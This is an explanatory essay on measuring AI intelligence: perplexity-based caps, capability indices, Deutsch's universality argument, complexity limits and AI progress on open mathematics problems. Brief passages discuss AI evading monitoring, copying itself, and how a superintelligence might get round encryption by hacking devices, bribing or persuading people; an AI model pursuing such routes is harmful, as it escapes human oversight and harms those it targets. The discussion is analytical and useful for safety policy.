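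The benchmark also has a practical limit, because the tasks in the version Ord discusses take people at most 16 hours, and METR advises against using it to estimate longer horizons. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that even within this range, the benchmark doesn't isolate task length. The short tasks tend to be easy, like a web search, while the long ones tend to need specialist knowledge, like programming a machine-learning system. A longer horizon may therefore show that a model knows more, not that it can keep going for longer. This matters a great deal for anyone who wants to treat the horizon as a measure of intelligence, though it may not matter much for someone who wants to know which jobs AI can take over.

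### A limit on how smart AI may become

These questions about scales became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going past each limit. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a commentary with the same title.

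They suggested *perplexity* as a yardstick. It measures how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI describes it as its "closest approximation of model IQ". Models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and before each token the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that for four tokens, the probabilities it gave to the correct one were 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that, 1/4, is the model's typical probability for the correct token. Perplexity is one divided by this number, or 4, which means the model's uncertainty was, on average, that of a choice among four equally likely options. A model that was always certain and always right would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is about 1.39 in this example.

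OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of text. Prediction and compression are equivalent because you can shorten a message by leaving out whatever the receiver can predict. To predict the last line of a proof or the next line of a program well, a model has to learn something about mathematics or programming.

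The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of the figures Pachocki published from tests on OpenAI's unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the loss fell from 1.4 to 1.1 bits per token, and the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model that treated every token as equally likely would face about 16 bits of uncertainty per token, and about 11 bits once it took into account how common each token was. The gap between an early chatbot and a system that does original mathematics is thus only a third of a bit, though later stages of training also account for part of the difference in ability.

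It is hard to predict which abilities a model will have at a given perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. The scale also has no useful mark for the human level. We could test how well people guess the next fragment of a computer program, but we would learn little about how well they design vaccines or run a company. So perplexity can't show how smart a machine is "relative to people", which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

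A cap on AI strictly needs only a measure that ranks more dangerous systems above less dangerous ones. An ordinal scale can do that without showing how many times more intelligent one system is than another. Pachocki would tie each limit to progress in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, so the question is whether perplexity at least ranks systems in the right order.

### Anthropic's reply

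In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss (the error in a model's predictions) an excellent research tool but points out that it measures only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers teach a model to write code or solve scientific problems by rewarding good results, and loss doesn't measure the skills it gains this way.

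The table shows some of Kaplan's figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them. The index is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, based mostly on internal tests. The web page *Epoch AI* warns that scores on this version aren't directly comparable with the public ECI scores.

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
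| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores on the index differ by more than 15 points. The comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 is worse for the proposal, because GPT-4.5 predicts text better but is less capable. A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

The pattern extends beyond a few models. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, so apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from sources other than lower loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download and found that, among those with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose about half as fast as the best scores overall, with a plausible range of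 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

The loss is also easy to change without changing what a model can do. Suppose two models predict a file of code equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the file into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, but not every other one. Each company also tests on its own private code, so according to oaoage only the slopes of the curves can be compared between companies. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

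Kaplan's most serious objection is that companies under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the cap doesn't cover and which he thinks might be the more dangerous way to make models capable. He would rather combine several measures, which according to oaoage would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief reports that he also raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies.

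In his essay, Pachocki already calls for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two scientists disagree less than their exchange may suggest. Kaplan's figures show that a cap on loss alone would not work. Loss is still useful because it can reveal that a company has trained a much stronger base model before reinforcement learning has brought out what the model can do.

### The word in laws and campaigns

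A law has to say what it covers, but legal and political documents use "superintelligence" in incompatible ways. On 29 September 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean artificial intelligence of any kind, which would include a spam filter. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI.

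The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, uses the word for something far more powerful, AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban on developing such AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. OpenAI sets a slightly different standard in a 2026 policy paper, which uses superintelligence to mean AI that can outperform the smartest humans, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI calls for New Deal scale policy overhaul*.

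Politicians can understand from the petition what its signatories fear, but a court would find its wording harder to apply. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and "significantly" needs a scale. A company could also defend itself by finding enough tasks at which its machine still loses to humans, or by splitting one such task into many. A machine might be dangerous for years before it indisputably met the definition.

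### Naming the dangerous abilities

AI companies' safety rules mostly avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by naming particular abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers state in advance which abilities would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can test for this by asking novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the key steps, some with the AI and some without. If 5 out of 100 succeeded without the model and 20 out of 100 with it, the model would have quadrupled the success rate, a result that has a clear meaning and doesn't require a measure of intelligence.

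A list of abilities is therefore more useful than a general score for deciding whether a system is too dangerous to release. A model that can break into a power grid is a threat whatever its general score, and whether or not it can write a good novel. The same is true of a model that can evade monitoring or copy itself to other computers. Tests for some of these abilities will produce numbers, but each number will measure only one ability, in its own unit.

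Other uses do need a common scale. To find out whether AI progress is accelerating, we must compare this year's gain with last year's, which requires choosing a cardinal measure and defending the choice. Anyone who claims that twice the computing power makes a machine twice as intelligent also needs to choose and defend such a measure. Such claims are much easier to check if we replace "intelligence" with a result that has natural units, such as the hours needed to finish a design or the number of days ahead that a weather forecast stays accurate.

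A general index can also make up for a weakness of lists, which contain only the dangers somebody has thought of. A sudden jump in the ECI or a sudden fall in loss gives developers a reason to look for abilities that nobody put on the list, although it doesn't show what the new model can do.

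## Could a superior mind differ from ours in more than speed and memory?

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used Vinge's remark about the fast-thinking dog to argue against the idea that faster computer chips will bring runaway growth in machine intelligence. He argued that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and it isn't clear that a higher clock speed can replace them. Walsh still expected machines to overtake us in 30 or 40 years.

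A faster mind gets more attempts in the same time. If a mind has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching some insight in a year of thought, running it a million times faster gives it about a 63 per cent chance within a calendar year. But if the mind never forms the kind of thought the insight requires, its chance is zero at any speed. Vinge's remark holds if a dog has no chance of reaching a human insight, but nobody has measured that chance.

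If dogs can't reach human ideas by thinking faster, people might be unable to reach some machine's ideas that way either, though Walsh doesn't draw this conclusion from the remark. That machine would have what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to Walsh that intuition is weaker evidence than an experiment. Most IQ tests have time limits, so extra speed would raise a score. People have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, since its brain is a neural network much like ours. Yampolskiy answers the objection that dogs lack the brain structures people use for language by citing reports of people who are missing most of their brain and still think almost normally. An Intel 286, a computer chip from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise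 live speech, but a faster 286 could.

These examples are not enough to support Yampolskiy's argument. The people with missing brain tissue still had human brains. The faster chip would recognise speech only if somebody had written a program for it, and the dog would likewise learn chess from a trainer. Learning a game from someone who knows it is much easier than inventing it. A dog would presumably fail an I.Q. test even with no time limit. Yampolskiy is right, though, that the question will stay open until someone can simulate a dog's brain accurately and speed it up.

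### Anything a person can do with paper

The opposite view starts from a discovery Alan Turing made in the 1930s. He described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following fixed rules, and showed that one such machine, now called *universal*, can imitate all the others if it has the right instructions and enough tape. A person with a pencil, enough paper and enough time can follow the same rules, and so can carry out any computation that a computer can. According to Yampolskiy, this is why some experts treat the human level as a special threshold. Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, describes a bolder principle, that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. If that is true, it can simulate brains, including brains far better than ours.

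The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, concludes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can". He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any universal computer can do the computations of any other. A brain may be slower than a machine or have less memory, but technology can make up for both, as it began to do with the invention of writing. Deutsch therefore rejects the worry that machines might one day surpass us as we surpass insects.

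In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch considers a suggestion by the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees suggests that, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics, we might be unable to grasp something beyond it that aliens can, because their brains have a special part that ours lack. Deutsch answers that this part could only be another computer. It would receive signals from the rest of the brain and send signals back, so an artificial device that calculated the same signals could do the same job in a human head.

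Deutsch can also explain the example of the fast dog. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. If so, the ape mainly lacks the program, and speeding up its brain would only run an ape's program faster. People already have the program that creates explanations, and Deutsch holds that every thinking being must create them in fundamentally the same way.

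Under this explanation, minds can differ in more than speed and memory, since apes and people do. Deutsch claims that there is only one such difference and that people already have the ability apes lack. Turing's mathematics can't establish that, because a universal computer can run a stupid program. A defender of Deutsch who writes online as alanf points out that Deutsch's term "universal explainer" means something other than a universal computer. That is a fair correction, but it means that Turing's proof doesn't support the claim about explainers.

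One recent critic would replace the term "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence". Researchers usually predict that future machines will have faster processing, more memory and copies that share what they learn, but the critic sees no new way of thinking among these advantages. The critic counts eight ways in which any mind can deal with conflicting demands or incomplete information, and argues that a machine could get better at these eight but never find a ninth.

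Even if the list is complete, it limits very little. A chess grandmaster and a beginner move the same six kinds of piece by the same rules, yet the grandmaster plays far better. The critic adds that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so an answer that nobody could ever explain to us wouldn't count as intelligent. But if a machine designs a drug that works, patients will get better whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning.

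### One answer by hand

Deutsch's argument is about what people could do in principle, which can be far from what they could do in practice. Suppose someone wants to work out by hand a single answer from a current AI model. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so let us assume that this one uses 100 billion stored numbers to produce each token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition for each number. A person who could do both in ten seconds, and never slept, would need about 32,000 years for the first token. An answer of 500 tokens, or about a page, would take 16 million years. Another 10,000 tokens of private reasoning before the answer would add more than 300 million years.

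The stored numbers would fill 400,000 books, at 500 numbers to a page and 500 pages to a book. If people made one mistake in every million steps, the calculations for the page would contain 50 million mistakes, though a second person could catch most of them by repeating each step. If all eight billion people on Earth took part, made no errors and divided the work perfectly, they could finish the page in about 17 hours.

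Deutsch accepts that such limits exist. He tells Patel that two people can have only so many conversations in a lifetime, and that some versions of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. Patel doubts that people can expand the speed and memory of their brains as easily as Deutsch supposes. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's position to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, even though they differ in speed and memory and none is perfectly universal.

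Deutsch replies to the point about imperfect machines in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He says that the computer he is speaking on has a finite memory and will eventually break down, but behaves exactly like a universal one as long as it doesn't reach those limits. A video call stays within them, but a calculation that takes 16 million years far exceeds the limits of a human life.

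The estimate also leaves out the hardest part, knowing what to calculate. Our patient calculator starts with 400,000 books of numbers that somebody else produced by training the model. Choosing a good method can matter more than speed. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a reader who starts at the top needs 500,000 looks on average. Opening the list in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the name and repeating this takes about 20. Even if the first reader is a thousand times faster, a reader using the second method will usually finish well before them.

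A person who didn't know the method could in principle find it by trying every possible procedure. But there are about 10^30 procedures that take 100 bits to write down, which is roughly the length of a twelve-letter word. Testing them all at a trillion per second would take 40 billion years. A mind better than ours at thinking of methods could therefore outperform us by far more than its speed advantage, even if Deutsch is right that we could carry out every step it takes.

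### Following steps and understanding them

Suppose the 16 million years of arithmetic produced an answer in Chinese. A person who did the arithmetic without knowing Chinese still wouldn't know what it meant. The philosopher John Searle used a similar case, the "Chinese room", to argue that following rules for handling symbols isn't the same as understanding them. In the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one participant says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time, they could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and still have nothing to say about the result. Another says they could have taught the rules of symbolic logic to their kindergarten self, but the child wouldn't have known what the rules were for or been able to work them out again after forgetting them.

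Deutsch likes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The participant who imagined the kindergarten lesson replies that the understanding then belongs to the person and the pencil together. If someone's brain were enlarged slowly enough for the new parts to become part of their mind, they might come to understand anything, but they couldn't go back and explain it to their earlier self. Deutsch's claim is much easier to believe about such a person than about people as they are now, and to the rest of us that person would be a superior mind.

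Against Deutsch, a participant in the same discussion argues that there may also be ideas no human can have. If so, we might never find out, because nobody can give an example of a thought that people can't think. This makes Deutsch's claim hard to refute and hard to confirm, since we would feel like universal explainers whether or not we were.

### A ball that can only get rounder

Chollet has given a different reason to doubt that any mind could be far above ours. In posts from March 2026, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is the learning efficiency of his 2019 definition, and he now adds that it has a best possible value. On this view, raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and once the ball is nearly round, more work changes little. He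 thinks smart people are close to the bound but not at it. Machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

Such a bound applies to a guessing game in which a player has to identify one of 1,024 equally likely words by asking yes-or-no questions. No question can be relied on to eliminate more than half of the remaining words, so no strategy averages fewer than ten questions. Even a mind a million times more intelligent would need ten, so a player who needs 12 can save only two, but one who needs 500 could save 490. Chollet's conclusion depends on people being close to the limit, and nobody has measured how close they are.

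Smith finds the idea plausible for some kinds of thinking. The mathematician Terence Tao can seem superhuman when he talks about his field, but Smith expects him to sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when he talks about where to have lunch. It may be impossible to be much better than that at choosing lunch.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell accepts that people learn well from few examples but argues that evolution refined this ability only for the kinds of problems our ancestors faced. People can keep about seven things in mind at once, which was enough for those problems. A notebook can store 500 more, but its owner still has to compare them a few at a time and may miss a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how its many parts affect one another,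 and scientists had worked on the problem for decades, with supercomputers, before AlphaFold solved it.

We can test Towell's argument on a simpler pattern, a lamp that lights whenever an odd number of its 20 switches are on. Someone who watched any seven switches while the others changed at random would find no connection with the lamp, which would be on half the time however those seven were set. But a person who thought to count how many of the 20 were on could predict the lamp every time. Towell is probably right that a small working memory keeps us from noticing patterns, though some of them will be easy to understand once somebody points them out.

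Smith suggests that there are "cloud laws", regularities that technology can use but that are too diffuse and complex for a person to grasp or pass on. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human conversation and made little progress. Language models then learned to write like people, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith wonders whether plasma, turbulent air and whole economies are also too complex for a textbook without being hopelessly chaotic. If they are, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary tools can keep up with a superior mind, because people have to break their knowledge into pieces small enough to explain to one another.

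A reader of Noahpinion objects that engineers already control many systems whose laws they don't know. Most industrial controllers work a little like a thermostat, measuring how far something has drifted and pushing it back. So cloud laws may be less useful than Smith hopes, although holding a temperature steady is much easier than designing something new. Language is a good example of a cloud law and protein folding may be another, but plasma and economies are still guesses. Smith also attributes the advantage to a computer's ability to hold huge amounts of data in working memory, so Deutsch could accept every example and still call it a difference in memory.

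### How to tell the difference

If a machine's only advantage over people is speed, people should catch up when they get more time. Suppose a machine solves 90 of 100 hard problems in an hour. Experts then work on the same problems with as much paper as they like. The table gives two invented outcomes.

| Time the experts have | Problems solved, if the machine is only faster | Problems solved, if the experts lack something else |
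|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 30 |
| 10 hours | 45 | 38 |
| 100 hours | 60 | 40 |
| 1,000 hours | 75 | 40 |

In the middle column the experts solve 15 more problems each time their hours increase tenfold. At that rate they would match the machine after 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. In the right-hand column they never solve more than 40, however long they work.

Researchers could run the same test on two AI models by giving the older one a thousand times longer to think. On tasks where it catches up, the newer model's advantage was equivalent to extra speed.

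A score that stops rising can be misleading, because the experts may have run out of patience or be about to have a good idea. The Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra, stayed open for 87 years until an AI model disproved it in 2026, and we can't know whether people would have needed another year or another thousand years. Deutsch could always say that the experts needed more time or more memory, so no experiment of limited length can prove him wrong. But in practice, an idea that would take us 16 million years to reach is as inaccessible as one we could never have.

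Teaching would be a more revealing test. After solving problems that had defeated the experts, the machine would teach them its methods, and they would try new problems of the same kind. If they succeeded, the machine would have been better at finding the methods, but people could still understand them. If years of good teaching left the experts able to check every step but unable to use the ideas themselves, a difference in kind would be the better explanation. Smith reports that Tao turned to AI for help in understanding the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture. So far, that looks more like a student learning from a good teacher than someone facing ideas he can't grasp.

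## Does a mind a thousand times faster solve problems a thousand times harder?

A mind that thinks a thousand times faster can take a thousand times as many steps before a deadline. If "a thousand times harder" only means "needs a thousand times as many steps", the faster mind can solve such problems by definition. But people usually picture a larger problem, such as a delivery round with more addresses or a plan with more parts. How much larger a problem the faster mind can solve depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists call the study of this growth *computational complexity*.

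Finding the alphabetically first name in a list of n names takes about n steps, because you have to look at each name once. Comparing every name with every other takes roughly n² steps, so a list ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, takes about n³ steps by the school method. There are 2^n possible combinations of n items, because each item can be in or out, so every extra item doubles the work of trying them all to find the best one.

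The table shows the largest n that a mind at normal speed can handle if it can take a trillion steps before its deadline.

| Steps needed | Example | Normal speed | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | Looking at every item once | 1 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1 million trillion |
| n² | Comparing every pair | 1 million | about 32 million | 1 billion |
| n³ | Multiplying two tables | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
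| 2^n | Trying every combination | 39 | 49 | 59 |

Only the top row shows a proportionate gain. A millionfold speed-up makes the largest problem the mind can solve 1,000 times larger when the steps grow as n² and 100 times larger when they grow as n³. When the steps grow as 2^n, the speed-up adds 20 items, and adding 20 more would take another millionfold speed-up.

A better method can save as much time as a faster mind. The n³ in the table is for the school method of multiplying matrices, and mathematicians have known since the late 1960s that other methods need fewer steps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that an OpenAI model proved in October 2026 that the number of steps need grow only about as fast as n^2.25, and proved in November that no method can do better. For matrices with 10,000 rows, going from n³ to n^2.25 means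 1,000 times fewer steps. That figure ignores fixed overheads, which are often large enough to make methods of this kind impractical. The November proof means that no future mind, however clever, will find a method whose steps grow more slowly.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Many problems have answers that are much easier to check than to find. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee whose boss wants a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs. But three billion users can form about 10^2,229 groups of 300, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all.

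*P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. *NP* is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check that quickly. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding large groups of mutual friends and finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities are both NP-hard. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to these, so either all of them have fast methods or none does.

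The P versus NP question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. Nearly all experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that NP-hard problems have no fast general method. Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine", but Aaronson wrote a week earlier that a proof felt close for the first time.

Whether P equals NP might matter less in practice than it seems. Computational Complexity points out that even if they are equal, the method that is fast in theory could be too slow to use, and that if they differ, ordinary programs could still work well on the problems people care about.

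### A box made of hard problems

Adams argues in the Pebblebed essay that hardness limits every possible mind, because complexity theory classifies problems without regard to who is solving them. Hard problems would therefore limit a superintelligence just as they limit us. Adams thinks people who discuss superintelligence often assume too much when they grant it godlike powers of calculation and then ask whether it could use them to seize a power grid or trick a student into mixing chemicals. Engineers could also create such limits on purpose, as cryptographers do when they design a code that an eavesdropper can't read without solving a hard problem.

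Others had already used complexity to argue against runaway machine intelligence. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who notes that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still find molecules hard to simulate. Naam supposes that designing a mind is an n² problem. A machine twice as intelligent as its makers could then design one only 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern answers that the machine could get 100 per cent by copying itself. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that people who work on computationally hard problems need never fear running out of work, and contrasted mathematics with chess and Go. But chess and Go are also computationally hard, and machines had already beaten the best players at both.

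Gwern sets out the reasoning behind such arguments step by step and considers every step questionable or false. On this reasoning, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so the best mind can solve only slightly larger cases than everyone else. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run. The conclusion would follow if all these steps were true.

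One weakness of this argument is that NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and a method that fails on those may do well on the cases that come up in practice. Researchers have found the shortest round trip through 85,900 cities. If their work had doubled with every city, a computer a million times faster would have let them add only 20. They succeeded because their methods rule out vast numbers of routes without trying them. Gwern also cites a planning program that solved a problem with about 20 million yes-or-no variables in 14.5 seconds.

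The Facebook problem has a shortcut of this kind too. Facebook limits each user to 5,000 friends, and each member's friends list must include everyone else in the group. Searching the lists one at a time therefore cuts the number of possible groups from about 10^2,229 to about 10^500. That is still far too many to try, but using the limit helps more than any conceivable increase in speed could.

People can also accept an answer slightly worse than the best. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, researchers have found a route that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. That is less than half a kilometre in every thousand, so a superintelligence with unlimited computing power could hardly improve on it.

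Gwern's point about approximation holds for some problems but not for others. Suppose a teacher wants to split a large school into two teams so that as many pairs of enemies as possible end up on opposite sides. A standard method guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible result. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for a whole range of problems, it is NP-hard to guarantee even slightly better results than this kind of method does. However, a guarantee has to cover the worst cases, and a particular school may be much easier to split.

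The last steps of the argument, about rewards, are the weakest. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3,358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2,882. That gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game, and if we treat that as its chance of winning, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Neither can play chess perfectly, but Komodo can beat Carlsen without doing so. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, similarly argues that robots that wanted to defeat humanity would only need better rules of thumb than ours, and wouldn't have to solve NP-hard problems quickly.

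Diminishing returns can also have large consequences. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as intelligent, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern thinks each extra neuron probably added less intelligence than the one before, but humans still took over the planet.

### What the complexity theorist conceded and what he kept

lazygraduatestudent and gwern argued about the essay in an online discussion. The first of these, who studies complexity theory, accepted most of the objections but thought Gwern went too far, because many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. Working out who would win from a random position in Go, with perfect play on both sides, might be beyond a quantum computer the size of the galaxy. The theorist agreed that an AI could crush every human player without being able to do this, since humans can't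 do it either.

Secret messages are a harder case for Gwern, because the human only has to set the problem. Suppose two people each have a device that only edits and encrypts text, and a wire connects the devices. The theorist argued that even a superintelligence couldn't read their messages without breaking the code or getting hold of a device. Gwern replied that spies seldom break codes and instead hack the computers at either end, and that an AI might send a drone to listen to the keyboard. The theorist answered that an AI that needs physical access isn't omnipotent, and that people would know what to guard.

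Both are partly right. The code limits the AI to attacks that people can see and try to prevent, and Adams wants to build on that limit. But the code protects only the message. An AI that can't read two people's letters could still outbid them, hack their bank or talk a third person into helping it. Even a proof that P and NP are different wouldn't show that any particular code is safe, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a useful code has to be hard to break nearly every time.

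The theorist also suggested treating a superintelligence as a very fast human instead of a god. Gwern asked whether one could likewise treat a human as a very fast chimpanzee. They did agree that complexity theory rules out omnipotence, but Gwern concludes in his essay that it establishes little else about what AI can do.

### What extra thinking time buys

Nobody can solve chess completely, so it is a good test of how much extra speed helps with an intractable problem. A rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling a program's thinking time adds roughly 50 to 70 points to its Elo rating, which is a logarithmic scale. The gain is smaller at the highest level, where most games are draws. If each doubling adds 60 points, thinking a thousand times faster, or about ten doublings, adds 600. That gives the faster program odds of about 32 to 1 in its favor against the same program at normal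 speed. The odds grow roughly as the square root of the speed, which is far less than proportionate, but the faster program would still win about 97 games in every 100.

Reasoning models allow a more direct test, because users can increase the *test-time compute*, the computation a trained model spends on thinking about one question. Charts of the results usually plot the percentage of right answers against compute on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on such a chart means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. Reaching 50 per cent might then take ten times as much compute as reaching 40 per cent, and reaching 60 per cent a hundred times as much.

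A model can also use extra compute to make more attempts at the same problem, but two models with the same score can benefit by very different amounts. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem will solve 65 per cent of them with ten independent attempts at each, and nearly all of them with a hundred. A model that is certain to solve 10 per cent of the problems and has no chance with the rest will still solve only 10 per cent after a million attempts.

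Real models fall somewhere between the two. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems in total. If it had had a one-in-eight chance of solving each problem on each run, the expected total would have been about eleven. In posts from October 2025 that Lightnews reproduces, Epoch AI estimated that the related model GPT-5 would probably solve less than half of the FrontierMath benchmark even with infinitely many attempts. Together, the available models had solved 57 per cent of the problems.

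The most careful recent test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), uses 68 important conjectures that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom picked them from the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. An AI model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

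Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. The table covers the 61 conjectures with more than one completed attempt. The model didn't solve any of the other seven.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost and time of cheapest success | Cost and time of most expensive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, 5 hours | $271, 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, 8 hours | $249, 17 hours |
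| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, 27 hours | $1,384, 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363, 20 hours | (only one) |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617, 41 hours | (only one) |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | | |

The first run cost about $20,000 and solved two conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much, and solved five. The extra time helped with problems 1, 548 and 571 but solved none of the 56 others. A model may sometimes have found an argument and then failed to write it in Lean, so the results could understate its ability.

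The same approach works much better on easier problems. Adamczewski (August 2026) reported in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* that the best model had settled 147 of 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Letting the model hand parts of the work to helpers and giving it a library of mathematical papers made no difference to its accuracy on these conjectures.

Better models seem to have helped more than bigger budgets. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the 68 conjectures, lists 17 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model. We can't compare the two efforts exactly, because OpenAI hasn't published what it spent on each failure.

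### Ninety-five years and 27 hours

The Erdős results were part of a larger run of solved problems. In December 2026, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean version of the proof has 17.4 million lines.

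Problem 1 in the table above illustrates what such a result involves. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number can be in a set of a given size. A set of 20 numbers allows 2^20 selections, or about a million, and their sums can't all be different unless the largest number is at least about 52,000.

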